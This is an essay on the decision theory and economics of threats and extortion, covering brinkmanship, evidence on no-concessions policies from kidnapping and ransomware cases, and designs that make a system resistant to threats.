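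The exchange identified three factors that matter for estimating q, though it didn't produce a precise definition. A threatener is more likely to gain from punishing a refuser if other targets learn about the punishment, would pay more as a result, and can't avoid the threatener.

### Brinkmanship

Brinkmanship means threatening to create a risk of harm that neither side will fully control. In the running example, the threatener could make refusal carry a 31% chance of the harm. The target's expected loss would then be 31 from refusing and 30 from conceding, so conceding would be slightly better. If the target refuses anyway, the threatener's expected loss is 3.1 instead of 10.

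The threatener must not be able to decide afterwards whether the harm happens, because it would then prevent the harm. Dixit and his co-authors describe brinkmanship as a deliberate and controlled loss of control. The smaller risk reduces the threatener's expected loss from carrying out the threat but doesn't by itself make the threat credible. In a single encounter, creating the risk after a refusal still leaves the threatener 3.1 worse off and gains it nothing, so it must commit in advance or expect a later benefit.

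The size of a threat matters to the threatener only because some targets refuse any threat, and the threatener then has to carry it out. Let s be the probability that the threatener has met such a target. Threatening certain harm is worthwhile only if the expected gain, 30(1 − s), is greater than the expected loss, 10s, so s must be below 0.75. If the threat carries a 31% risk of harm instead, it is worthwhile as long as s is below about 0.91. Brinkmanship, which threatens a risk of harm rather than certain harm, can therefore be profitable against groups with a larger share of stubborn targets.

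*Brinkmanship*, a chapter of the textbook *Games of Strategy*, applies this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis. Its illustrative payoffs for the United States are −10 for nuclear war, −2 for accepting the missiles and 1 for a Soviet withdrawal. A moderate Soviet government gets −8 from war, −4 from withdrawing and 2 if the United States accepts the missiles, so it withdraws only if the risk of war is above 60%. A hard-line government prefers war to withdrawing, so no threat would make it withdraw.

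In the chapter's model, the risk of war that the United States could accept depends on the probability that the Soviet government is hard-line. If that probability is below about 0.27, even a threat of certain war is worth making. Between 0.27 and 0.38, only a smaller risk is acceptable, and it must still be above 60% to work. Above 0.38, any risk high enough to persuade a moderate government is too high for the United States to accept. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. The chapter treats this as his estimate of the probability that the Soviet leaders were hard-line. That range extends both below and above 0.38, so under the model he may or may not have had a usable threat.

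Schwarz and Sonin found that brinkmanship can also overturn Shavell and Spier's result for costly threats. As in the earlier model, neither side can make a binding commitment, and both would lose if the harm occurred. But the blackmailer can take an action that triggers the harm with some probability less than one. If the harm doesn't occur, the blackmailer can take the action again. Both sides observe everything that has happened, and neither is averse to risk.

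In the equilibrium that Schwarz and Sonin construct, the victim makes regular payments. If the payments stop, the blackmailer repeatedly takes the risky action until they resume. If the blackmailer ever fails to punish a missed payment, the victim stops paying for good, so taking the risk protects the blackmailer's future income.

Suppose the future payments are worth 30 to the blackmailer and the harm would cost it 10. An action that triggers the harm with probability p is worth taking if 30(1 − p) is greater than 10p, which is true when p is below 0.75. If the only available action is certain to cause the harm, the blackmailer won't take it, because it would lose 10 and receive no later payments. If the risk is high enough to make the victim pay but low enough for the blackmailer to accept, the victim may end up paying almost as much as it would lose from the harm.

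Schwarz and Sonin give the example of Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who blackmailed Louis XV. He held secret letters that revealed French preparations to invade Britain, and he demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing them all would have made him a hated traitor, and the French court did not take his demands seriously. He then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints about the rest. Each hint did a little damage and created a risk that the English would find and steal the letters. France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

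The model has another equilibrium in which the victim never pays and the blackmailer never acts, because the blackmailer expects no payment to follow, so the model doesn't show that a victim has to pay. In other equilibria, the victim regularly stops paying, the blackmailer takes a risk, and the payments resume. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that British concessions and occasional attacks by the Irish Republican Army fit this last pattern. But the model allows so many outcomes that it is difficult to test against one conflict.

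The result also fails if the blackmailer can do harm only a fixed number of times. The blackmailer would have no reason to use its last opportunity, so the target could ignore that threat, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier one. A target should therefore find out whether the blackmailer can keep creating small risks or doing small amounts of damage.

Schelling recommended dividing a threat into steps. A donor country may be unwilling to end all its aid to a government that misuses some of it. A threat to make a small cut after each misuse is more believable, and the first few cuts show that others will follow. If the threatener has only one large punishment available, the target can use the same method and do the forbidden thing in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify the punishment.

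### What a target can observe

A target can rarely observe q directly, but it can look for evidence about what the threatener would do after a refusal:

- what following through would cost the threatener, and whether it would gain anything;
- whether a contract, agent or physical arrangement would make it hard to back down, and who could still cancel it;
- whether later victims would learn of the refusal and the punishment;
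- whether the threatener can carry out part of the threat, and has done so;
- what it did after earlier refusals and earlier concessions.

The target must also allow for accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, Ellsberg and his immediate superiors put the probability of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because they thought American nuclear superiority would force any rational Soviet leader to back down. According to Dixit and his co-authors, Ellsberg later realised that more senior officials had been right to give much higher estimates, because the leaders were losing control of events. A Soviet missile crew shot down an American plane after a local commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, and the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

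Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis as thirteen daily steps. Each day, either government can concede, and if neither does, war breaks out with a probability that rises from 1% on the first day to certainty on the last. Neither government knows how bad war would be for the other. Governments that fear war most tend to concede early, so one still holding out is probably tougher than it first appeared. In the model, the total risk of disaster is nearly 60%. Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs are guesses, and they based some on Kennedy's own estimates, so the figure is not independent evidence of how close war came. But the model shows how a small daily risk can become a large one if each side waits for the other to give way.

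An error in estimating q matters only if it puts the target on the wrong side of the threshold. The table shows how much the target would lose by choosing wrongly in the running example, assuming that a concession ends the threat and leads to no further demands.

| True q | Loss from conceding | Expected loss from refusing | Cheaper answer | Extra loss from the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
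| 0 | 30 | 0 | Refuse | 30 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | Refuse | 20 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 25 | Refuse | 5 |
| 0.35 | 30 | 35 | Concede | 5 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 60 | Concede | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | Concede | 70 |

Mistakes near the threshold do little harm. The worst mistake is to dismiss a threat that the threatener is certain to carry out, which loses 70 more than conceding. Paying a bluffer wastes at most 30 in a single encounter, but it can lose much more if it attracts further demands.

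When the target is unsure of q, the one-shot rule uses its average estimate. Suppose the target thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. The average is 0.35, so the target should concede and lose 30. If it could learn the true value, it would refuse at 0.1, with an expected loss of 10, and concede at 0.6, losing 30. Its average loss would then be 20 instead of 30, so it should be willing to pay up to 10 for the information.

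A threatener that knows how the target judges credibility can produce the evidence the target looks for. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that being better at predicting an opponent can be a disadvantage, because the opponent can then make commitments that the better predictor will recognise. If a target reliably detects binding commitments and concedes to them, a threatener can gain 30 by making one. If the target can't detect them and would refuse anyway, a threatener that commits only loses 10 by following through. But the target's inability to detect commitments protects it only if the threatener knows about it before committing. If the threatener commits without knowing, the target refuses and loses the full 100.

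## Choosing between yielding and a rule of refusal

An agent that judges each threat separately concedes whenever it expects to lose more by refusing than by conceding. If threateners learn this, they have reason to threaten it more often, and judging one threat at a time leaves out those later threats. To choose between yielding and a rule of refusal, the agent has to compare how many threats each policy would bring as well as how much it would lose by each response.

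### The break-even rule

Suppose that over some period a yielding agent would receive T threats, and a refusing agent in the same position would receive R. The yielding agent loses c each time, or T × c in all. The refusing agent loses q × h on average each time, or R × q × h in all. Refusal costs less when

R/T < c/(qh).

In the running example, c is 30 and h is 100. If threateners always follow through (q = 1), the threshold is 0.3, so refusal has to prevent more than 70% of the threats. An agent that yields to ten threats loses 300. An agent that refuses does better than this if it receives two threats, losing 200, but worse if it receives four, losing 400.

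A lower q favours refusal, because each refusal then costs less on average while each concession still costs 30.

| q | Expected loss from one refusal | Number of refusals that cost as much as ten concessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 15 |

Once q falls below 0.3, refusal is cheaper even if it deters nobody, which is the threshold for a single threat again.

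The right q is the one for threats that still reach an agent known to refuse, and it may be higher than the average. Bluffers have little reason to threaten an agent known never to yield. The remaining threateners may be spiteful or want publicity, and are more likely to carry out their threats. An agent that estimates q from the threats other people receive could therefore underestimate the expected harm from refusing.

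The gap between R and T comes from the agent's reputation. Suppose two threats would arrive whatever the agent did, and each concession attracts 0.8 further threats on average. Conceding to the first two brings 1.6 more, conceding to those brings 1.28 more, and the total approaches ten. An agent that refuses the first two receives no others. If each concession attracted only 0.5 further threats, an agent that yielded would receive four in all and lose 120, while one that refused the original two would still lose 200 at q = 1.

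An agent also takes a loss to acquire a reputation for refusing. At q = 1, a first refusal loses 70 more than conceding would have, so it has to spare the agent at least three later concessions to be worthwhile. The agent can't recover the 70 if nobody will threaten it again or if nobody hears about its refusals.

A target can try to build a reputation for refusing in advance. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a target who announces that she will never give in would lose credibility by giving in later. The announcement therefore raises c, the cost of conceding, and makes her refusal easier to believe. The paper also considers several people threatening the same target at once, each with a larger threat than the last. The target could not satisfy them all, which gives her more reason to refuse.

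### Repeated demands and imposed goals

The break-even rule treats threats as separate events, but a threatener can often use the same threat again. Suppose a warehouse manager ships medicines for a charity, and a man threatens to burn the warehouse down unless she lends him a lorry for a week. The charity would lose 100 in the fire and 30 by lending the lorry. She believes him and lends it. The next week he makes the same demand. She can't recover the first 30 whatever she does, so she again compares 30 with 100 and concedes. After four weeks the charity has lost 120, more than it would have lost in the fire, and the man can still burn the warehouse down.

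She makes no mistake in any one week if she considers only that week's demand. Yet part of the charity's transport now serves the man's purposes, which neither she nor the charity values. He has given her an imposed goal, one that an agent pursues only because someone would otherwise harm it or something it cares about. Her rule sets no limit on how much of the charity's work he can redirect, as long as the loss from meeting each demand is smaller than the expected harm from refusing. If he knows the rule and she is certain he would follow through, he can ask for almost 100 each time.

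Refusing late can be worse than either refusing at once or continuing to concede for a while. If the manager refuses the first demand and the man threatening her burns the warehouse, the charity loses 100. If she concedes three times before refusing and he then burns it, the charity loses 190.

If a yielding agent expected all four demands, it would refuse the first, so the threatener has reason to present each demand as the last. An agent that always believes the threatener will keep yielding.

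### Whether conceding ends the matter

A target also needs some assurance that conceding will end the matter, which can be hard to get in ransomware cases. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Many attackers now steal copies of the files, with or without encrypting the originals, and threaten to publish them. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), Veeam's report on cases handled by its victim-advisory subsidiary Coveware, notes that a victim can test a decryption key immediately. A victim that pays for the deletion of stolen files, however, may receive only a message saying that the attackers have deleted them.

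Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the case of LockBit, a ransomware group that police forces disrupted in February 2024. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial incentive to keep its promises. Police discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. The advisers had assumed that LockBit would want to protect its reputation with later victims, but those victims could not check whether it had deleted anything. LockBit could therefore break its promise without harming its reputation until the police seized its systems.

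A threatener may be unable to keep its promise even if it intends to. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. After a reported ransom payment, a second group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the affected customers, who remained exposed to further extortion. Veeam says Icarus itself appears to have been compromised. In a smaller case in 2020, the attackers disappeared for several weeks during negotiations, then said a virus had made their whole team ill. Coveware first took this for an excuse but later concluded that they had probably caught Covid-19.

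Paying may also invite new threats. Experts cited in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* said that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again, because attackers know they will pay. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* describes repeat targeting as the norm and advises victims to close the entry point before they restore their systems. That advice suggests another reason for repeated attacks, since an open entry point can let attackers back in whether or not the victim paid.

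The *Cyber Extortion Review* also describes two casino companies hit by ransomware within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million. The other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. Some executives concluded that paying is cheaper. If a company expected to face the same choice repeatedly, with q = 1, refusal would have to prevent more than 85% of attacks to cost less. But the comparison assumes that a single $15 million payment ends the extortion. Seven such payments would cost $105 million. The comparison also leaves out any other losses the attack caused the company that paid.

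### Evidence from kidnapping

The case for a rule of refusal depends heavily on how many threats it prevents. Kidnapping offers some evidence, because governments have followed different policies on it for decades. The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973, when members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian.

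In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) asked whether refusing concessions affects how often terrorists kidnap a country's citizens. They used a statistical model that treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimates when that rate changed. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries whose governments reportedly paid ransoms (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland).

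*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports how often kidnappers in its data obtained concessions.

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

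Brandt and colleagues estimated that kidnappers' success in obtaining concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013 as a whole, the increase was 26% to 57%. In a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler described the result as "trading one for one", meaning that a government that wins a hostage's release by giving in can expect about one more person to be kidnapped.

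These estimates are less clear-cut than that summary implies. Eight of the ten conceding countries also belong to the European Union group, so the two groups don't provide independent evidence. Concessions also freed the conceding countries' hostages in fewer than a quarter of the recorded cases, although the records may miss some payments because governments often deny paying. For the United States and Britain, the study estimates an increase in kidnappings that refusal avoided, not an observed fall. Americans were still the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped since 2001, and Sandler expected them to remain so whatever their government did.

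Jenkins reached a more sceptical conclusion. He reviewed RAND's case studies from the 1970s, a database of terrorist incidents, and three recent studies, including the one by Brandt and colleagues. For 1970 to 2016, the database recorded kidnappings of 356 Americans, 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which had the clearest policies of refusal, thus had more recorded kidnappings than France and Germany, which were widely believed to pay.

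These counts don't show that refusal fails. There may have been more Americans than Germans in dangerous places, and the database doesn't give the number of people at risk. The number of Americans kidnapped each year ranged from one to nineteen and averaged eight, so a moderate effect of policy would be hard to see. Kidnappings of Americans rose from 66 in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 48 in the following decade, and Jenkins found no clear pattern.

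He gives several reasons why a policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers. Some don't know about it. Others may not believe it, and the United States gave them grounds for doubt in the 1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran to try to free hostages in Lebanon. Many don't care, because they want something the American government doesn't control. Criminals can collect ransoms from families and employers, whose payments the policy never prohibited. Terrorists can also gain publicity or use hostages as shields, even if nobody pays.

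The two works disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues tracked kidnapping rates over time in groups of countries and estimated what would have happened under another policy. Jenkins relied mainly on case histories and comparisons between nationalities. Both sets of numbers could be right, because refusal could have prevented some kidnappings of Americans even if Americans remained the most common victims.

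Researchers also disagree about how kidnappers choose victims. Refusing to pay ransoms can protect a country's citizens only if kidnappers know people's nationality before seizing them and take it into account. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton of West Point, which found that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever was available. A 2017 study by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman of 1,185 Western hostages also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers after 2001 often operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. The kidnapping rate for Europeans could therefore have risen there for reasons unrelated to ransoms.

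A ransom may still encourage kidnapping in general. It can pay for more operations and show other groups that kidnapping works, without making the payer's own citizens more likely than other people to be the next victims. Comparing kidnapping rates across nationalities would miss this effect, because the rates would rise for everyone.

Jenkins finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". Brazil's government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador kidnapped that December. Argentina's government refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Refusal may have protected officials there, but partly by shifting the threats to executives.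 Uruguay also refused, and kidnappings continued there.

By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means. He also notes that American families routinely paid ransoms to ordinary kidnappers in the United States, where kidnapping remained uncommon because kidnappers were likely to be caught and severely punished. Whether threateners are caught and punished may therefore matter more than whether their victims pay.

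Other studies find that concessions have an effect but don't settle its size. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) found that, of the factors it examined, past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings. Brandt and Sandler also worked on the 2016 study, so the two findings are not fully independent. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019) examined 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005 and found a nonlinear relationship between the share of successful negotiations and later terrorism. If that is right, each additional concession doesn't always add the same number of attacks, and a single figure such as "one for one" could mislead.

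Even if refusal prevents kidnappings, it may not save hostages' lives. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. Suppose policy explained the whole difference. Refusal would then reduce deaths among hostages only if it cut kidnappings to less than 26% of the number under concession (0.12/0.47). If we treat the 64% to 87% increase as the difference between the two policies, refusal would cut kidnappings only to between 53% and 61% of that number, so more hostages would die.

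That is the least favourable case for refusal. Jenkins thinks the jihadists' hostility to the United States explains part of the difference in killings. With the same estimates of kidnapping, refusal would do as well as yielding if it raised the death rate from 12% to between 20% and 22%. The calculation also leaves out the suffering of captivity and the harm that ransoms pay for. Jenkins suggests measuring a ransom by the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy. A government that counts the later victims of those rifles has a larger c, and so a stronger reason to refuse.

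### Evidence from ransomware

Ransomware offers a more recent test, because many more victims now seem to refuse. Veeam reports that 19% of the victims in Coveware's cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 36% two years earlier and the lowest rate it has recorded. Only 15% paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. Coveware's clients may not be typical of victims in general.

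Claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025, while 28% of victims paid, according to findings from the blockchain research company Chainalysis reported by The Record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives the rate as 29%, down from 63% in 2024. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected later discoveries to bring the total to around $900 million, close to its revised figure of $892 million for 2024. If attacks rose by half while total payments stayed level, the average income from a claimed attack fell by about a third.

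Many ransomware groups run websites where they post data stolen from victims. A count based on these posts can't show whether refusal encourages or deters attacks, and attacks may have risen by less than the count suggests. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?*, a summary of a discussion by security specialists, notes that posts may increase because fewer victims pay and attackers carry out more of their threats. Suppose there are 100 attacks each year and attackers post the name of every victim who refuses. If the share paying falls from 63% to 29%, the number of posts rises from 37 to 71 with no increase in attacks. The real figures are unlikely to be so simple.

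It is also unclear how widely victims have stopped paying. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations, found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of roughly 50%. This may differ from Coveware's figures partly because it covers only victims with encrypted data, who can receive a key and test it, whereas many of Coveware's clients face threats to publish stolen data. If more attackers now steal data without encrypting it, the overall payment rate can fall even if victims with encrypted data pay as often as before.

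Payment rates can fall without organisations adopting a rule of refusal. Chainalysis attributes the fall to better responses to attacks and greater scrutiny from regulators, while Veeam points to victims' growing doubts that payment will achieve anything. An organisation with good backups has a smaller h, and one that doubts the attackers' promises expects less from paying. Either could refuse after considering only the threat it faces, and would pay if h or the expected benefit of paying were large enough.

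### Attackers who can't see the policy

A reputation for refusing protects an agent only from threateners who know about it and choose their targets accordingly. Suppose ten threateners would target an agent that yields, and only those who know that an agent refuses will leave it alone. The agent then does better by refusing only if more than seven of them know when q = 1, or more than four when q = 0.5. If none of them can tell which agents refuse, R equals T and refusing prevents no threats against the agent that refuses.

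Ransomware groups differ in how carefully they choose their victims. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized companies and costly, targeted attacks on larger ones. The Akira group exploited a single software weakness to attack record numbers of victims in July and August 2025. It usually demanded less than other groups, and a higher share of its victims paid. An attacker that breaks in wherever it finds a particular weakness has little reason to study each victim's policy on paying.

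Silent Ransom, a group that steals data from prominent law firms, has more reason to investigate its targets. Its members telephone employees while posing as technical support, and some have walked into offices. This takes time and carries a risk of arrest, so a firm known never to pay would be a poor target. But the group may know only that law firms in general have secrets worth protecting. In that case, a firm that refuses may still be attacked because other firms are willing to pay. Local and state governments may have a similar problem, since Sophos found that 72% of them paid, the highest share of any sector.

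Attackers who can't distinguish between targets respond to the average payment rate. One organisation's refusal barely changes that average, and it bears the whole loss while the benefit is spread among all potential victims. Each organisation may therefore do better by paying, even if all of them would be better off if everyone refused.

The average rate of payment may also have to fall very far before attacks stop being profitable. The Record reports that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and that the median ransom payment in 2025 was $59,565. An attacker would need fewer than one victim in a hundred to pay that median ransom to recover the cost of access. Attackers also spend time and risk prison, so the true threshold must be higher. Still, the figures help explain why attacks can continue when most victims refuse.

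A legal ban on payments is meant to solve this problem by making everyone refuse together. It could also help attackers recognise refusers, because a victim's sector or country is easier to see than its private policy. But Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time with little apparent effect. He warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and make criminals of families trying to save a relative, and that prosecuting them would be difficult and repugnant to many people.

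A ban on ransomware payments may be easier to enforce than a ban on ransoms paid by families, since companies keep accounts and have regulators. But ransomware payments may also be easy to conceal, and a cheap attack remains profitable even if only a few victims break the law. These secret payments would keep the attacks going, and organisations that obey the ban would suffer the threatened harm.

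## Making a system that threats do not move

Choosing a policy of refusing threats doesn't ensure that the agent will refuse when one arrives. A shopkeeper who has resolved never to pay may change his mind when he sees the gun, and a computer system that evaluates each demand separately will pay whenever paying looks cheaper than refusing. The designer needs something that makes the system refuse even then, and that threateners can recognise beforehand.

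A designer can make an agent resist threats in at least four ways: give the threatened loss no weight, give refusal a value of its own, bind the agent to refuse, or stop the agent from receiving or understanding the threat. These designs differ in what a threatener has to know, what happens if it carries out the threat, and how the agent behaves in the usual case, when nobody is threatening it.

### Giving the loss no weight

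Suppose a computer system keeps a clinic's medical records. An intruder demands 30 and threatens to erase the records, which would cost the patients 100. If the system doesn't care whether the records survive, the threat gives it no reason to pay.

People may adopt this defence too. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) repeats a second-hand report that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them harder to discipline. For example, someone who cares little about being injured is hard to threaten with injury.

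The system's indifference can deter a threat only if the intruder knows about it. Most intruders would assume the system cares about the records, since its job is to keep them. They would then threaten it, be refused, and perhaps erase the records to frighten other clinics. An intruder who knows the system is indifferent can instead send the demand to the clinic's director, who cares about the records and can order the payment.

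The system's indifference doesn't protect the patients. If the intruder erases the records, doctors no longer know the patients' allergies and past treatment, and the patients are still 100 worse off.

Indifference may do more harm when there is no intruder. Suppose the disk has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and a backup costing 1 a year would reduce the loss from any erasure to 10.

| | Indifferent system | Refusing system |
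|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on backups | 0 | 1 |
| Patients' expected yearly loss from disk failure | 5 | 0.5 |
| Patients' loss if an intruder erases the records | 100 | 10 |
| Loss that the system itself counts in that case | 0 | 10 |

The refusing system buys the backup because it saves the patients 4.5 a year at a cost of 1. The indifferent system has no reason to buy it. It might also delete the records to free disk space, and a rival who wanted them gone could offer it 1 to delete them instead of making a threat.

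The backup also weakens the threat. Once the intruder can destroy only 10 in value, even an agent that yields to threats would refuse to pay 30. A system that cares about the records therefore has a reason to protect them, and once they are protected, it does not need to be indifferent to them to resist threats to erase them. A backup does not help if the intruder threatens to publish the records.

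A designer might try making the system disregard only those losses that someone inflicts to influence it. Such a system would still back up its records against disk failure. But it would count a loss of 100 if the disk failed and nothing if an extortionist erased the same files. If the disk were about to fail with no backup, the system would prefer to let an extortionist erase the records first.

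### Giving refusal a value of its own

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests a different way to change what the agent wants. In his example, Stormy considers demanding hush money from Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald refuses and exposes her, both suffer, because his secret comes out and everyone learns that she is a blackmailer. A CDT agent that minds only its own losses would pay. But suppose Donald is so proud that he would rather expose them both than submit. He would then refuse under CDT, and if Stormy knows this, she has no reason to blackmail him.

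Schwarz offers this as an alternative to FDT. It changes the agent's preferences but not how it chooses. He observes that CDT agents with a "vengeful streak" would rarely face blackmail too.

Pride makes a system reliably refuse threats only if the pride is at least as large as the threatened loss. If it is smaller, a threatener can succeed by asking for little enough. Suppose the clinic's system has no backup and counts an extra loss of 80 whenever it gives in to a threat. An intruder who is certain to follow through demands 30 and threatens a loss of 100. Conceding counts as a loss of 110, so the system refuses. If the intruder lowers his demand to 10, conceding counts as a loss of only 90, and the system concedes.

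The threatener must therefore know how proud the agent is, not just that it is proud. A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that an agent in Donald's position benefits if others think he is irrational, and that he could pretend to be. Schwarz agreed, but thought there was also a sense in which such agents would do better if they really were irrational and always had been. An agent that only pretends to be proud will pay if a threatener persists, and others may find out. But it can still avoid the harm by paying when a threatener is certain to follow through.

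If a threatener carries out its threat against a proud system, the patients lose 100 when they could have lost 30. The system counts this as the better result, but only because the designer gave it a preference that the patients don't share. The designer should therefore leave the pride out when judging whether the design works. Schwarz describes a suitable test, which is to ask what kind of agent an engineer would build to score the most utility over its lifetime. The answer depends on the agent's surroundings, since a proud agent would do badly among threateners that can't recognise pride and always follow through.

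The effect of pride on ordinary behaviour depends on how the designer puts it into the agent's preferences. Two versions can produce the same refusals:

- **A penalty of 80 for conceding.** If there is an even chance of follow-through, receiving a threat and refusing it costs the agent 50 on average, so the agent tries to avoid threats.
- **A reward of 80 for refusing.** The same threat is now worth 30 to the agent (80 − 50), so the agent has reason to provoke threats.

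Either version also makes the agent more likely to turn down a good trade that it has mistaken for a threat.

Vengefulness differs from pride because it gives weight to what happens to the threatener. Suppose the system values each unit the threatener loses at w and each unit the threatener gains at −w. Conceding is worth −30 − 30w to the system. If the threatener is certain to follow through and loses 10 by doing so, refusing is worth −100 + 10w. The system therefore refuses if w is above 1.75. With w at 2, it would also give up as much as 20 units to make the threatener lose 10. The designer would need to confine this preference to parties that have threatened the system, or the system would do damage without provocation. Even then, it might go on pursuing a threatener that had already given up.

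For a world like ours, Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent cooperates where a selfish one would not. But threateners can also target the people it cares about, so the agent would still need some pride to resist those threats.

### Binding the agent

An agent may be unable to concede even if it wants to. Banks fit their vaults with time locks that the staff can't override, so a robber gains nothing by threatening them. Schelling also mentions police officers who write a car's registration number on a numbered ticket that nobody can erase. If the officer does this before speaking to the driver, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Many universities protect their teachers similarly by not letting them change a recorded grade.

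The threatener has to know about the device and believe that the target can't undo it. Some lorries therefore carried signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". Without the sign, a robber might beat the driver to make him open a lock he couldn't open.

When a time-locked vault fails to deter a robber, the clerk in front of it can't save himself by conceding, even if he would gladly do so and the bank would agree. Similarly, if a clinic's payment system permanently blocked transfers to extortionists, the director couldn't pay an intruder to stop erasing the records. She would still have good reason to buy backups, because the block affects only her ability to pay.

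These devices also cause problems when nobody is making threats. The bank can't open its vault early for an honest customer, and the teacher can't correct a grade he recorded by mistake. Requiring several signatures on a cheque makes it harder to force one person to pay, but it also delays ordinary payments.

A law can bind people by penalizing concessions without making them impossible. Schelling's example is a law in England, long ago, that made it a grave offence to pay off pirates on the coast. A village that expected a penalty of 80 for paying would make the same calculation as an agent with pride worth 80, and pirates could overcome its resistance in the same way, by threatening greater harm or demanding less. Unlike pride, though, a penalty works only if the authorities are likely to discover the payment.

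An agent can also give the decision to someone else. Schelling notes that a business can use a collection agency to recover its debts, making itself unavailable to debtors who would plead with it or threaten it. This protects the business only if the debtors can't bypass the agency or threaten its staff instead. Rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes it harder for a criminal to know whom to threaten or bribe.

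A delegate who is hard to threaten may also be hard to persuade. For example, a debt collection agency may refuse a debtor who has a good reason for paying late, and the business that hired it will not find out.

### Keeping the threat from being received or understood

A threat can't influence someone who never receives it. Schelling's examples include a child who is crying too loudly to hear "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about", and a witness in custody who can't be told what false evidence to give. He also suggests a law, which he calls perhaps impractical, that would confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping occurred, leaving the kidnapper nobody to ask for a ransom.

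Making oneself available to a potential threatener can create a threat that would not otherwise exist. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo intends to execute a prisoner but has no reason to torture him until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo wants to sleep with her, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother. Schelling writes that she got "negative value out of her trip".

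The threatener must know that its messages aren't reaching the target. If it thinks they are, it may commit to the threat and then have to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to look impassive, avoid catching anyone's eye and act as if they can't tell one rioter from another.

If a target blocks communication and the threatener follows through anyway, the target suffers without having had the chance to concede. Blocking communication also stops useful messages. If a clinic's system deleted every email that mentioned erasing records, it would miss threats from intruders, but also a disk manufacturer's warning that a disk might erase records.

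Schelling includes "drugging his brain" in a list of ways someone might evade extortion. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turned this idea into a story he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. Unless the man opens it within five minutes, the robber will start shooting the man's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away.

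Giving up the gold might not save anyone, because the family could tell the police about the robber's car, which gives the robber a reason to kill them even after he is paid. Refusing is also dangerous, because the robber may kill one child to show that he means it. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room and telling the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tries torture, the man cries out that it is agony and asks him to continue.

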